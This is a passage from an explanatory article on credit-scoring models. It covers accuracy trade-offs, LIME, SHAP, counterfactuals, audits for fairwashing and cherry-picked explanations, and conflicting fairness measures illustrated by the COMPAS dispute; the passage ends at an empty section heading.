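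The traditional scorecard can lose much more. On a Taiwanese dataset of credit-card defaults, Kanziga and colleagues found an AUC of about 0.72 for logistic regression and 0.775 for XGBoost. Given 100 random pairs of one borrower who defaulted and one who didn't, the scorecard would rank between five and six fewer pairs correctly than XGBoost. On a second dataset, which records who has a bank account in four East African countries, the gap in AUC was only about 0.02.

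As a compromise, Kanziga and colleagues added a boosted-tree correction to a scorecard. This recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy, but rural respondents were 18 percentage points more likely than urban ones to get a prediction that depended heavily on the opaque correction. People with at most primary education were 32 points more likely to get one than those with more schooling. A lender using such a model would have the weakest explanations for the applicants who may have the most trouble challenging a refusal.

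The strongest evidence for a trade-off comes from a newer kind of opaque model. Developers train it in advance on huge numbers of tables, most of them artificial. Given a lender's past cases and a new applicant's details, it then makes a prediction without further training. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compared 33 methods on 14 sets of loan data, and two of these pretrained models had the best average results. Their advantage was largest where data were scarce or defaults rare.

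The public leaderboard TabArena supports the same conclusion. *TabAbax* (2026) reproduces its October 2026 results for 38 classification datasets. The best pretrained model, LimiX-2, beat the other models 94% of the time, compared with 61% for LightGBM, 55% for XGBoost, 48% for the EBM and 25% for a linear model. Win rates exaggerate small differences, but the leaderboard also measures how far each model falls short of the best one on each dataset. That gap averaged 22% for the EBM, 20% for XGBoost and 4% for LimiX-2.

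So Rudin's claim has held up well against boosted trees, at least for additive models, and less well against the best models of 2026. The accuracy lost by choosing a readable model also depends on the data. In the heart-disease study, which had 88,413 people in its test set alone, a pretrained model reached 0.8440, only 0.001 above the EBM. It took 19 minutes to score the same people the EBM scored in a tenth of a second. A bank with a long lending history may lose very little accuracy by choosing a readable model, while a lender launching a new product may lose more.

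Benchmarks keep the data fixed, so they also don't test Rudin's argument that readable models help people improve the data. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electricity grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%. Being able to read the models helped her team find errors in the data, and fixing them improved the predictions significantly.

A developer therefore has to measure the loss of accuracy on its own data, and should try several readable models. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, compared seven on 79 yes-or-no prediction tasks and found that none was consistently the best. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends starting with a simple model and measuring the improvement from each increase in complexity. Rudin suggests considering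 a rule that any organisation introducing an opaque model must report how accurate the readable alternatives were. It seems reasonable for a bank to ask a supplier for the same information. A readable model can still be unfair, as Amsterdam discovered with one it built to screen welfare applications.

### LIME

Suppose the bank chooses an opaque model anyway. The model takes the applicant's income and number of missed payments and returns an approval score between 0 and 1. The bank lends if the score is 0.50 or higher. The applicant has missed two payments, and her score is 0.20.

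LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, fits a simple model to the opaque one in the neighbourhood of a single case. It needs no access to the inside of the model, only the ability to query it:

1. Invent a large number of applicants by varying her income and missed payments at random.
2. Ask the opaque model to score each of them.
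3. Give each invented applicant a weight, which is larger the more closely they resemble her.
4. Fit a simple model, usually a weighted sum of a few inputs, to those scores.
5. Report the weights in that simple model as the explanation.

In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model *g* that minimises

$$\sum_i w_i\,\bigl(f(z_i)-g(z_i)\bigr)^2 + \text{complexity}(g), \qquad w_i = e^{-d(x,z_i)^2/\sigma^2}$$

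where *f* is the opaque model, *x* the real applicant, *z* an invented one, and *d* the distance between them. The developer chooses σ, which sets the size of the neighbourhood.

For this applicant, LIME might find that each missed payment lowers the score by 0.17 and each extra £1,000 of income raises it by 0.01. These figures show her which inputs the model is sensitive to around her current values. The fitted line describes only people close to her, so it doesn't show that another £30,000 a year would get her to 0.50. In the opaque model, her score may stop rising with income long before that point.

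A different σ can give different weights, and so can a second run with new random applicants. Some of the invented people may also be impossible, such as a 20-year-old with 15 years in the same job, and the model's scores for them are weak evidence about real customers.

### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. For a scoring model, the players are the inputs and the winnings are the difference between the applicant's score and the average score. The usual software is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017.

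The calculation needs to know what the model would predict from only some of the inputs. To find the score for "income only", the program keeps her income, fills in the missed payments from other applicants' records, and averages the results. Suppose it finds:

- knowing nothing about her: 0.60, the average score
- knowing only her income: 0.50
- knowing only her missed payments: 0.40
- knowing both: 0.20, her actual score

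The effect of learning her income depends on what the program already knows. It lowers the score by 0.10 if income comes first but by 0.20 if it comes second. The Shapley value is the average over all possible orders:

| Order | Change due to income | Change due to missed payments |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 0.50 − 0.60 = −0.10 | 0.20 − 0.50 = −0.30 |
| Missed payments first | 0.20 − 0.40 = −0.20 | 0.40 − 0.60 = −0.20 |
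| Average (Shapley value) | −0.15 | −0.25 |

The two values add up to −0.40, exactly the difference between the average score of 0.60 and hers of 0.20. For any number of inputs *n*, the value of input *j* is

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

where *S* runs over every set of the other inputs and *v*(*S*) is the score when the program knows only the inputs in *S*. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *j*.

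Twenty inputs have more than a million subsets, so programs often estimate the values from a sample. Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) warn in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* that approximate versions can be less faithful. For decision trees, there is a faster exact method.

The applicant learns that her missed payments lowered her score more than her income did. A US lender could use that ranking to pick the principal reasons for its refusal notice. But the values are relative to the average applicant, so a different comparison group would change them. If the bank compared her only with people it had approved, the starting point would be higher, and a larger gap between it and her score would be divided among the inputs.

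The developer also has to decide how to fill in the missing inputs. Suppose people on low incomes miss more payments. If the program draws values for missed payments from all applicants, it creates some unlikely combinations of income and missed payments. If it draws them only from people with incomes similar to the applicant's, the explanation attributes some of the effect of missed payments to income. Neither choice is simply correct, and the applicant will rarely learn which one the bank made.

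### Counterfactual explanations

In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the EU's top court suggested that a counterfactual explanation might be enough. To produce one for the loan, a program looks for the smallest change to the inputs that would have altered the decision. That means finding an altered applicant *x′* who is as close as possible to the real one and whom the bank would approve:

$$\min_{x'}\ d(x,x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') \ge 0.50$$

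It might first try one missed payment instead of two, which gives a score of 0.38 and another refusal. With no missed payments, the score is 0.55, above the threshold. The bank can write, "If you had missed no payments, we would have approved your loan."

Removing the missed payments raises her score by 0.35, although their Shapley value is only −0.25. Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. The counterfactual keeps her income fixed and compares two missed payments with none. The Shapley value compares her with the average applicant, who may also have missed a payment, and its average includes cases in which the program has not yet been given her income. An applicant who took −0.25 to mean that her score would rise by 0.25 without the missed payments would expect a score of 0.45 and another refusal.

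There is usually more than one counterfactual. A higher income might also have been enough, and whether that is a "smaller" change depends on how many pounds the developer treats as equivalent to one missed payment. Developers commonly divide each change by how much that input typically varies among applicants. This makes the units comparable, but it doesn't measure how hard the change would be for her. Rudin similarly objects to telling someone that 1,000 dollars less debt would have got them a loan, since the smallest change may differ from person to person. Some programs, such as DiCE, therefore offer several different counterfactuals.

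A counterfactual also omits the inputs that it leaves unchanged. The applicant doesn't learn that her income lowered her score, or that she would pass by only 0.05 and might fail again if her income fell slightly. A bank could add what Prajescu and Confalonieri (2025), in *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI*, call a semi-factual, a fact that would have made no difference. For example, telling her "We would have refused you even with twice as long in your job" could save her from waiting needlessly.

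### What none of the three methods establishes

All three methods describe the model. Changing an input and running the model again shows what causes the *score* to change, but not what causes people to default. Missed payments may predict default because both follow from losing a job. Or the applicant may have missed hers because of a bank error, in which case they are not evidence about her. The model treats the two situations alike, so a faithful explanation of it cannot distinguish them either.

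The methods also can't determine which inputs she can change. She cannot undo two missed payments, so the counterfactual above shows what decided the case but leaves her nothing to do except wait for the record to age. A developer can set the program to keep certain inputs fixed, such as age, or to let them change in only one direction. Changing one input can also change another. If she takes a better-paid job, her income goes up but her years in the job go back to zero, so a counterfactual that raised only her income would be misleading.

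She also can't tell from a contribution of −0.15 whether the bank was right to use that input. If the model used her postcode, LIME or SHAP could list it as lowering her score, just as they would list missed payments. Deciding whether the postcode is a *proxy*, a permitted piece of data that reveals a protected characteristic such as race, requires looking at groups of applicants and at the law. An explanation can still help her see what to check. If it lists a debt that she repaid last year, she can ask for a correction.

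### A ranking of methods against the AI Act

Different explanation methods can disagree about the same decision, and a dishonest company can manipulate some of them, so a bank needs a basis for choosing between them. Sovrano and colleagues tried to provide one in April 2026 by ranking ten after-the-fact methods against the EU's AI Act. They left out readable models used directly for decisions.

They rated each method from 1 to 5 on seven properties in three groups:

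- **Faithfulness:** whether the explanation includes only inputs that mattered, whether it misses any that did, and whether it covers the model's full reasoning.
- **Robustness:** whether similar cases get similar explanations, and whether the explanations resist deliberate manipulation.
- **Complexity:** whether the explanation is short, and how much detail it gives.

A legal expert on the team then decided which properties each provision of the Act requires. Mandatory properties had a weight of 1, preferable ones 0.75 and partly required ones 0.5. The final score was the average score of the property groups that the provision requires, with a maximum of 1. Methods that explain only single cases were unsuitable for Article 11, which calls for documentation of the whole system.

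| Provision | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 86: explanation to the affected person | SHAP, 0.80 | Anchors, 0.68 | RuleSHAP, 0.67 |
| Articles 13–14: information for deployers, and human oversight | SHAP, 0.84 | RuleSHAP, 0.70 | Partial dependence plots, 0.65 |
| Article 11 and Annex IV: technical documentation | SHAP, 0.76 | RuleSHAP, 0.73 | Partial dependence plots, 0.70 |

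Anchors produces a short if-then rule, and the model nearly always gives the same output when the rule's conditions are met. RuleSHAP uses Shapley values to extract a set of rules from a model. A partial dependence plot shows how the average prediction changes as one input varies.

SHAP leads under Article 86 because Sovrano and colleagues gave exact Shapley values top marks for including every input that mattered and no others. SHAP scored 3 out of 5 for brevity. LIME got the lowest possible rating for both stability and resistance to manipulation. Under the study's formula, it scores 0.40 for Article 86, the lowest of the nine methods that qualified.

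The order below first place means little. DiCE, the counterfactual program, also scores 0.67 by the same formula, level with RuleSHAP and just behind Anchors. One more point for stability would put DiCE second. The study found that its rankings stayed the same when the legal weights changed by up to 0.2, but that test did not vary the 1-to-5 ratings.

Those ratings are judgements based on published research. ChatGPT drafted them, and the three researchers then changed every one. The researchers describe the results as indicators, not proof of compliance. One of them, Sovrano, had proposed RuleSHAP in 2025, so he was rating his own method. Nobody gave the explanations to refused applicants, and none of the seven properties covers whether a person could understand an explanation or act on it. For an Article 86 request, the ranking gives a bank some reason to prefer exact Shapley values to LIME,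 but no good reason to leave out a counterfactual.

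## Checking that an explanation is true of the model

Suppose the bank's letter gives the applicant's two missed payments as the main reason for the refusal. She did miss them, and lenders usually care about missed payments, so she would probably believe the letter. But the model may have given the missed payments little weight and refused her mostly because of her postcode. The letter would read the same either way, so someone has to test the explanation against the model to find out whether it is faithful.

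Researchers have often skipped this check. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of about 300 papers that proposed new explanation methods. One in three relied on anecdotal evidence that the explanations were good.

### Different reasons for the same decision

Rawal and colleagues show how far methods can disagree. They took a neural network that had predicted diabetes for one person and explained that single prediction in four ways:

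| Method | Pushed towards diabetes | Pushed away from diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients (how the output responds to a tiny change in each input) | Family history, the most important factor | |
| SHAP | Glucose, the most important factor | Body mass index |
| LIME | Glucose, body mass index | Insulin |
| Integrated gradients (gradients added up along a path from a neutral input) | Glucose, body mass index | Blood pressure |

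A doctor using SHAP would tell the patient that their body mass index counted against a diagnosis of diabetes, while a doctor using LIME would say it counted in favour. Both methods may be correct, since they make different comparisons, but their disagreement lets an organisation choose the explanation it prefers.

The reasons for a decision can also change when the model changes. A *Rashomon set* is a group of models that make similar predictions in different ways. Suppose the bank has two equally accurate models, one relying mainly on missed payments and the other on debt. People who miss payments often have heavy debts, so the two models refuse nearly the same people, including our applicant. "You missed two payments" would then be a faithful explanation of the first model's decision but a poor explanation of the second's.

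Tests that compare an explanation with a list of the "right" factors can miss such differences. Rawal and colleagues give the example of two simple formulas with two inputs each. One has weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and the other 0.5 and 0.3, so the first input counts 2.3 times as much as the second in one formula and 1.7 times as much in the other. A test that checks only the order and direction of the factors gives any explanation the same mark for both formulas. A checker therefore needs the exact version of the model that made the decision, because if the bank retrains it, the reasons may change even if the decisions hardly do.

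### Changing the factors that an explanation names

The most direct test is to change a factor that is important according to the explanation and see whether the output changes. In the earlier example, removing the applicant's missed payments raised her score from 0.20 to 0.55, so they mattered. If the letter had given her short time in her job as the reason, but doubling that time had left her score at 0.20, the letter would have been misleading. Researchers average the resulting changes in output over many cases. They also change the supposedly unimportant factors, which should have little effect.

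This test has two weaknesses. Like LIME, it can rely on invented people who could not exist. The tester must also choose how to change the inputs, and Rawal and colleagues point out that certain choices can make the test repeat SHAP's or LIME's own calculation, which gives that method a perfect score.

The first weakness is serious when a company is dishonest, because it can give an unfair model explanations that look fair, a practice researchers call *fairwashing*. Rawal and colleagues checked whether the test would catch this, using one public dataset on credit and two on crime. Their models decided by sex or race alone, but LIME or SHAP would attribute the decisions to a harmless factor. A good test should score the explanation that names sex or race higher. In ten comparisons, the version of the test that changes the "important" factors favoured a false explanation three times, and the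 version that changes the "unimportant" ones did so seven times. For one of the credit models, the first version gave the true explanation 0.032 and the false one 0.148.

Their alternative, AXE, is meant for the usual situation in which nobody knows the model's true reasons:

1. Take the factors that the explanation ranks highest for one person.
2. Find the real cases that are most similar to that person on those factors alone.
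3. Use the model's outputs for those cases to predict its output for the person.
4. Repeat for everyone, and report the share of correct predictions.

On the same credit model, AXE scored the true explanation 1.000 and the false one 0.680, and it ranked them correctly in all ten comparisons. AXE uses only real cases, so how the model treats invented ones doesn't affect the scores.

Ten out of ten is a good result, but the problem was easy because each model relied on a single factor. Rudin's objection also applies to AXE, because an explanation can score well by naming factors that predict the output, even if the model doesn't use them. A high AXE score therefore doesn't prove that an explanation is true, though a low one is a good reason to distrust it.

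### Randomising the model

If an explanation reflects what a model learned, it should change when someone destroys what the model learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested this on image classifiers, using maps that highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered. They replaced the parameters of a large network that recognises everyday objects with random numbers, one block of layers at a time, starting from the output end. After each step they compared the new map with the original.

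Guided Backprop and Guided GradCAM produced almost the same maps however much of the network was randomized. The maps from plain gradients and GradCAM changed, as they should. For integrated gradients, the correlation between the old and new maps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, if the measure included whether each pixel counted for or against the answer. Yet the outline of a bird was still visible after several more blocks had been randomized, so someone judging by eye could have thought the explanation still held.

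Another version of the test used networks trained on images with shuffled labels. The networks memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels but could only guess on new images. Guided Backprop still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had learned to recognise it. An edge detector, which involves no training, produces similar pictures.

Later work narrowed the problem to particular methods. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) examined eight methods and found that those that leave the gradients unmodified all respond to randomisation. For several of them, it omitted the final step of multiplying the map by the image, a step that can leave the image's outline in the map.

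A bank can run the same check by retraining its model on shuffled repayment records. If the applicant's explanation barely changes, the bank should stop using that explanation method. If it does change, the bank knows only that the explanation depends on the model, and the explanation could still be wrong.

### Planting a known fault

A checker can also build a model with a fault and see whether the explanations reveal it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, added a hospital tag to hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty. A model that estimated age from the X-rays could then learn to rely on the tag instead of the bones. They also tried stripes and a blurred background, and repeated the work with knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They counted a model as faulty if adding the mark to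 a clean image switched its answer to the marked category more than 85% of the time, and as sound if this happened less than 10% of the time.

When the checker knew about the tag and looked at tagged images, the explanations were fairly good. On a similarity scale where 1 is identical, saliency maps from four methods scored 0.65 to 0.81 against a map highlighting only the tag. But the maps for sound models, which ignored the tag, still scored 0.46 to 0.61 against that same tag-only map, so a checker could easily have rejected a sound model. None of the four methods reliably revealed the blur.

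Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model themselves, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Among people who weren't warned about possible faults, the median rating for a faulty model was 4 without explanations and 3 with any of the three kinds of explanation. The explanations made people more cautious, but a 3 is neutral and wouldn't have stopped the hospital or the bank from using the model. Among people who were warned, only one group gave a lower median rating, which was 2. That group saw explanations that measured how strongly the model responded to a named concept, such as stripes.

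*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) soon proposed a different measure and concluded, more hopefully, that some methods may reveal faults the checker doesn't know about. Both studies mainly concern images, so a lender should run its own trial. It could add a meaningless column to its data, such as the last digit of the form number, edit the training records so that the digit predicts default, and train a model on them. If the explanations for that model don't list the digit, they would probably miss a real fault of the same kind. The lender should also train a sound model on the unedited records, to count false alarms.

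### Cherry-picked counterfactuals

A method can pass all of these tests and still produce several true explanations of one decision, and the bank can then choose the one that embarrasses it least. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) defines this practice. A provider uses one or more models and one or more explanation methods to produce a set of candidate explanations for each person, and has a criterion for ranking them, including a rule for ties. A counterfactual is *cherry-picked* if it is not the top-ranked candidate under the provider's true criterion. The definition assumes that the criterion is reasonable and that the provider fixed it before seeing the results.

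In one of their examples, a lender refuses a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000. These are two of the changes that would have got her the loan:

| Changes | Number of changes | Overall distance from her |
|---|---|---|
| Male, with an income of €28,000 | 2 | 1.044 |
| Permanent job, an income of €26,000, aged 31 | 3 | 1.025 |

If the lender ranks explanations by fewest changes, the top one reveals that her sex affected the decision, and sending her the other one is cherry-picking. But both criteria are standard, so if anyone asks, the lender can claim that it always ranks by overall distance, under which the explanation it sent narrowly comes first. Hinns and colleagues call this kind of concealment "omittance".

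They then tested whether an auditor would notice, using census data on income. The provider ran the counterfactual program DiCE ten times for each person and secretly avoided any explanation that changed sex, marital status or family relationship. When the provider claimed to rank explanations by distance, an auditor with its code could rerun everything and see that some of the reported explanations were not the closest. When it claimed to prefer the fewest changes, many candidates tied, and the practice was detectable in none of the first ten cases and eight of the first 100. At that rate, an auditor who checked ten randomly chosen cases would have about a 43% chance of finding nothing wrong, and would need to check about 36 for a 95% chance of finding a bad case.

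Detection was harder when the auditor didn't know the random seeds, the numbers that start a program's random choices. Hinns and colleagues made 100 pairs of runs on the same 500 people, using the same seed for both runs in a pair. One run allowed all changes and the other forbade the sensitive ones. In 25 pairs, the restricted run needed fewer changes on average, so by that measure the dishonest provider looked better than the honest one. This can happen because DiCE stops at the first answer that works, and forbidding some changes can lead it to a shorter one by luck. These results come from one dataset, one kind of model and mostly one program. A method that searches every possible change would leave less room for luck, though the provider could still switch criteria.

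Refused applicants who pool their letters have even less information. Hinns and colleagues show that if applicants know nothing about the model, the method or the criterion, they cannot establish cherry-picking at all. They might still catch a lender that falsely claims to use a simple model. Suppose the letters imply that earning more than €50,000 gets women accepted and men refused. A model that only adds up weighted inputs cannot behave like that, so the lender's claim must be false.

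### What outsiders can establish

Outsiders can also pool letters to test whether the explanations match the decisions, but they often need a very large number. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) treats an explanation as a simple rule that should agree with the model for people within some region around the applicant. To check the rule, an outsider needs the decisions on other people in that region. If the region contains 1% of applicants, 1,000 letters will include about ten of them, but if it contains only one applicant in a million, finding ten takes about ten million letters.

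Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that, in the worst case, the number of letters must grow roughly in inverse proportion to the share of people in the smallest region. Regions can be extremely small when a model has many inputs. In an artificial example with *d* inputs, they show that an explanation that uses a weighted sum of the inputs must either be wrong for at least a sixth of its region or cover at most 3^(1−*d*) of all cases, which is less than one in a billion with 20 inputs.

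The proof concerns yes-or-no decisions on randomly drawn cases, and it needs at least some inputs that vary continuously. It doesn't cover SHAP, whose explanations have no clear region where they apply. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg accept that outsiders can check if-then rules on small tables, so their conclusion that groups of users can never audit explanations is too strong. If a bank says it refuses anyone with two missed payments and an income under £20,000, a consumer group can show that the rule has exceptions by finding one approved applicant who fits that description.

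*XAudit* (2022) reaches a more optimistic conclusion about auditors who can send a model their own queries. In its experiments, explanations greatly reduced the average number of queries these auditors needed. But it leaves incorrect explanations to future work, so it doesn't help an auditor who suspects that the explanations are false.

Fairwashing sometimes leaves statistical traces. Some companies explain an opaque model with a simple stand-in that imitates it. Shamsabadi et al. (2022), in *Washing the Unwashable*, measured how closely the stand-in matched the model for different groups of people. The differences between groups were significantly larger for deceptive stand-ins. A large difference is a reason to investigate, but it isn't proof of deception, because an honest stand-in is imperfect too and may fit a small group badly.

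Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, collect the theoretical limits of explanation methods. They call explanations fair if people who are alike in every relevant respect get the same range of explanations whatever their sex or race. Their main claim is that any after-the-fact method that uses only a model's inputs and outputs will give identical explanations for some fair model and some unfair one. They conclude that such methods are "structurally incapable" of certifying fairness.

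They support this with a proof sketch, which needs several assumptions:

- The checker sees only inputs and outputs, and never the model's parameters or training data.
- The checker's queries differ from real cases, so the model can behave well on the queries and badly on real people.
- The checker makes no causal assumptions. Nobody can observe the same applicant as both a man and a woman, and simply changing the entry for sex ignores whatever else in her record would have been different.

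The proof sketch does not apply if a checker can inspect the model, or can test it on real applications that the bank cannot distinguish from ordinary ones. It shows only that a deceptive model could exist, not how common such models are. Popoola and Sheppard acknowledge that the earlier research behind it consists of particular deceptive models. A full general proof would have to go further than their sketch.

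They also describe a passed audit as a "lower bound" on fairness. This seems wrong even by their own argument, since a thoroughly unfair model could pass. A failed audit is more informative because it shows at least some of the unfairness.

Despite these limits, Popoola and Sheppard recommend a six-step audit. The auditor first compares decisions between groups, then compares the explanations. The third step is to change only the protected characteristic and see whether a person's explanation changes, and the fourth is to check whether one group would have to do more than another to get approved. The auditor then repeats the work on later data and, finally, asks people from the affected groups whether they understand the explanations. A computer can do the first four steps, so a bank has little excuse for omitting them.

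### What a checker should ask for

A regulator or independent auditor who wants to know whether the bank's letters are true should ask for four things:

- **Access to the model.** This means the version that made the decisions, preferably with its parameters and training data. With a readable model, the checker can recalculate the applicant's score directly and confirm that the bank used the same formula.
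- **The explanation method and all its settings.** These include the comparison group for SHAP, the neighbourhood size for LIME, and the ranking criterion and tie-breaking rule for counterfactuals. The bank should have recorded them before it produced any explanations, since it could otherwise choose a criterion to fit the answer it wanted.
- **Repeat runs.** The checker should rerun the reported explanations with the bank's random seeds and then try others. Hinns and colleagues suggest that regulators require a fixed set of seeds in advance, so that a provider cannot keep trying until it gets a convenient result. Even a perfect match shows only that the stated procedure could have produced the letter. The bank may have tried other procedures and kept quiet about them.
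- **Test cases that the checker chooses.** Most should be real applications, drawn at random and numerous enough to expose a practice that shows up in only a few per cent of cases. The checker should add some pairs that differ only in sex or another protected characteristic, and should not tell the bank in advance which cases they will use.

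## Measuring and reducing bias in a scoring model

Finding bias requires comparing groups of applicants, even if every letter the bank sends is true. The steps, in order, are to name the groups and the harm, obtain data on who belongs to which group, choose a measure, test the model, change it if necessary, and test it again in use. Most of the dispute is about which measure to choose, because several reasonable ones conflict with each other.

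A *paired test* looks like a quicker route. The tester gives the model two applications that differ only in, say, sex, and compares the scores. But if the model never receives the applicant's sex, the scores will be identical, even if the model penalises employment gaps that more women than men have. (Paired tests work better on language models, which can pick up sex or race from a name.)

### Naming the groups and the harm

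The errors that cause the most harm depend on how people use the score. A lender harms applicants mainly by refusing those who would have repaid, and a welfare office mainly by investigating people who did nothing wrong. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, points out that some American services use reoffending scores to decide who gets extra support, so a high score, which can be a burden elsewhere, may help the person who receives it.

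Before testing, the developer should list the groups to compare, including combinations of them, because a model can score women fairly on average and still score immigrant women unfairly. Each subdivision leaves fewer cases, so small groups need either more data or more caution about the result.

### Obtaining data on protected characteristics

To compare refusals by ethnic origin, a bank must know, or at least estimate, each applicant's ethnic origin. The GDPR puts special limits on data about ethnic origin, religion, health, sexual orientation and a few other matters. Sex and age are not on that list, so a bank can compare men with women under the ordinary privacy rules.

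The July 2026 amendment to the AI Act, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), added an Article 4a that covers the restricted data. Developers of high-risk systems may "exceptionally" use it to find and correct bias, but only to the extent strictly necessary and only if they meet every one of these conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
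- Technical limits prevent reuse, and security is state of the art, including pseudonymisation.
- Only authorised people have access, under strict and documented controls.
- No other party receives the data or gets access to it.
- The developer deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed this data and why nothing else would have worked.

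The article extends the same permission to deployers, and to developers of other AI systems, where the bias is likely to endanger health, safety or fundamental rights or to cause unlawful discrimination. It does not require them to look for bias. The EU's data protection bodies asked in January 2026 to keep the strict necessity test, according to the National Law Review. The law firm VdA says the final text reinstates it.

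Two of the conditions may hinder good testing. A ban on access by other parties makes it hard to give the records to an outside auditor, who may have to send in test code and receive only totals. A developer that deletes the data as soon as it has corrected the bias will also need to collect the data again to check whether the correction lasted, which it did not in Amsterdam.

### Four measures, one example

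Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for loans. In group A, 60 would repay, and in group B, 40 would. In both groups, the model approves 90% of those who would repay and 15% of those who would not.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 60 | 40 |
| Approved, and would repay | 54 | 36 |
| Approved, but would default | 6 | 9 |
| **Selection rate:** share of the group that the model approves | 60% | 45% |
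| **True positive rate:** share approved among those who would repay | 90% | 90% |
| **False positive rate:** share approved among those who would default | 15% | 15% |
| **Precision:** share who would repay among those approved | 90% | 80% |

The *four-fifths ratio* is the lower selection rate divided by the higher one, here 45/60, or 0.75. US federal agencies adopted it in 1978 as a rule of thumb for hiring. They generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method disadvantages a group. The audits New York City requires for hiring software report a similar ratio.

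Whether this model is biased against group B depends on the measure used. Members of group B who would repay have the same 90% chance of a loan as similar members of group A, which suggests it is not biased. But the ratio of approval rates is below four-fifths, which suggests it is. One could even argue that the model is too generous to group B, because 20% of the bank's loans to that group go bad, compared with 10% of its loans to group A.

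### Why the measures conflict

The bank could equalise the selection rates by approving 60 people in group B as well. Only four of the people it currently rejects in that group would repay, so at least 11 of the 15 extra loans would go to people who default. Precision in group B would fall to 67% at best, and its false positive rate would rise to at least 33%.

Suppose the bank instead equalises precision by approving the same 36 good payers in group B but only four defaulters. The false positive rate in group B would then be 7%, compared with 15% in group A. The bank would approve 40 people in group B, and the four-fifths ratio would drop to 0.67.

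No cleverer adjustment avoids this. Write *p* for the share of a group who would repay, TPR for the true positive rate and FPR for the false positive rate. Then

$$\text{selection rate} = p \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-p)\cdot \text{FPR}$$

If both groups have the same error rates, their selection rates differ by (*p*<sub>A</sub> − *p*<sub>B</sub>)(TPR − FPR), which is 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15 in the example. The gap is zero only if the groups repay equally often or if the model is useless because it approves good and bad payers at the same rate.

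For precision, Chouldechova rearranges the definitions into a single equation. In the terms used here, it is

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{precision}}{\text{precision}}\cdot \text{TPR}$$

The false positive rate is 1.5 × 0.111 × 0.9 = 0.15 for group A and 0.667 × 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.15 for group B. If *p* differs between the groups but precision and the true positive rate are the same, the false positive rates must differ. The main exception is a model that never approves a defaulter.

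The bank could achieve both equal selection and equal precision by approving 40 people in each group, 36 of whom would repay. But it would then refuse 24 of the 60 good payers in group A and only four of the 40 in group B.

The conflict between measures also arises when human loan officers make the decisions, so it is no reason to go back to them. A model can also do worse for one group on every measure at once, and the bank can't then blame a trade-off. For a lender, the true positive rate is probably the best main measure, because it tracks the people wrongly refused. The bank should choose its main measure before testing, as it should with the settings of an explanation method, and publish the other measures too.

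### The COMPAS dispute

This conflict lay behind a public argument over COMPAS, a tool for estimating reoffending. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with whether they were arrested again within two years. It counted both medium and high scores as "higher risk", so a false positive here is a person with a medium or high score who was not arrested again.

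| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Arrested again within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Labelled higher risk | 59% | 35% |
| Labelled higher risk, among those not arrested again | 45% | 23% |
| Labelled low risk, among those arrested again | 28% | 48% |
| Arrested again, among those labelled higher risk | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded from the third and fourth rows that COMPAS was biased against black defendants. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied that a higher-risk label meant about the same for both races, as the last row shows. Chouldechova's equation shows how both could have their figures right. Because the two groups had different arrest rates, a score with equal precision for both had to have unequal error rates. Raising the cut-off for "high risk", as some critics suggested, did not remove the imbalance.

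*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) reached a similar result for scores without a cut-off. If a score of 7 means the same likelihood of reoffending in both groups, the groups' average scores will generally differ among people who reoffend, among people who do not, or both. The exceptions are again perfect prediction and equal rates of reoffending.

ProPublica's data also contained a mistake. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that the reporters had put the overall rate of reoffending at 45.1% when it should have been 36.2%. The mistake inflated the figures in the first and last rows of the table but hardly changed the error rates, so ProPublica's main finding still held.

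Which measure matters more depends on what the court does with the label. Chouldechova works out the effect of giving everyone labelled high risk a longer sentence. The average difference in sentence between two groups is the extra time multiplied by the difference in how often they get the label. If the label added a year, black defendants who would not reoffend would serve, on average, about two and a half months more than white defendants who would not reoffend. It is hard to see how equal precision would justify the extra time to those black defendants.

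Another weakness of Northpointe's defence is that it treats an arrest as proof of reoffending. If police arrest black people more readily than white people for the same conduct, part of the difference between 51% and 39% comes from policing, and the model is equally precise for both groups only in predicting arrests. None of the measures in the table can detect this, because they all use the same arrest records.

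### Where the bias gets in

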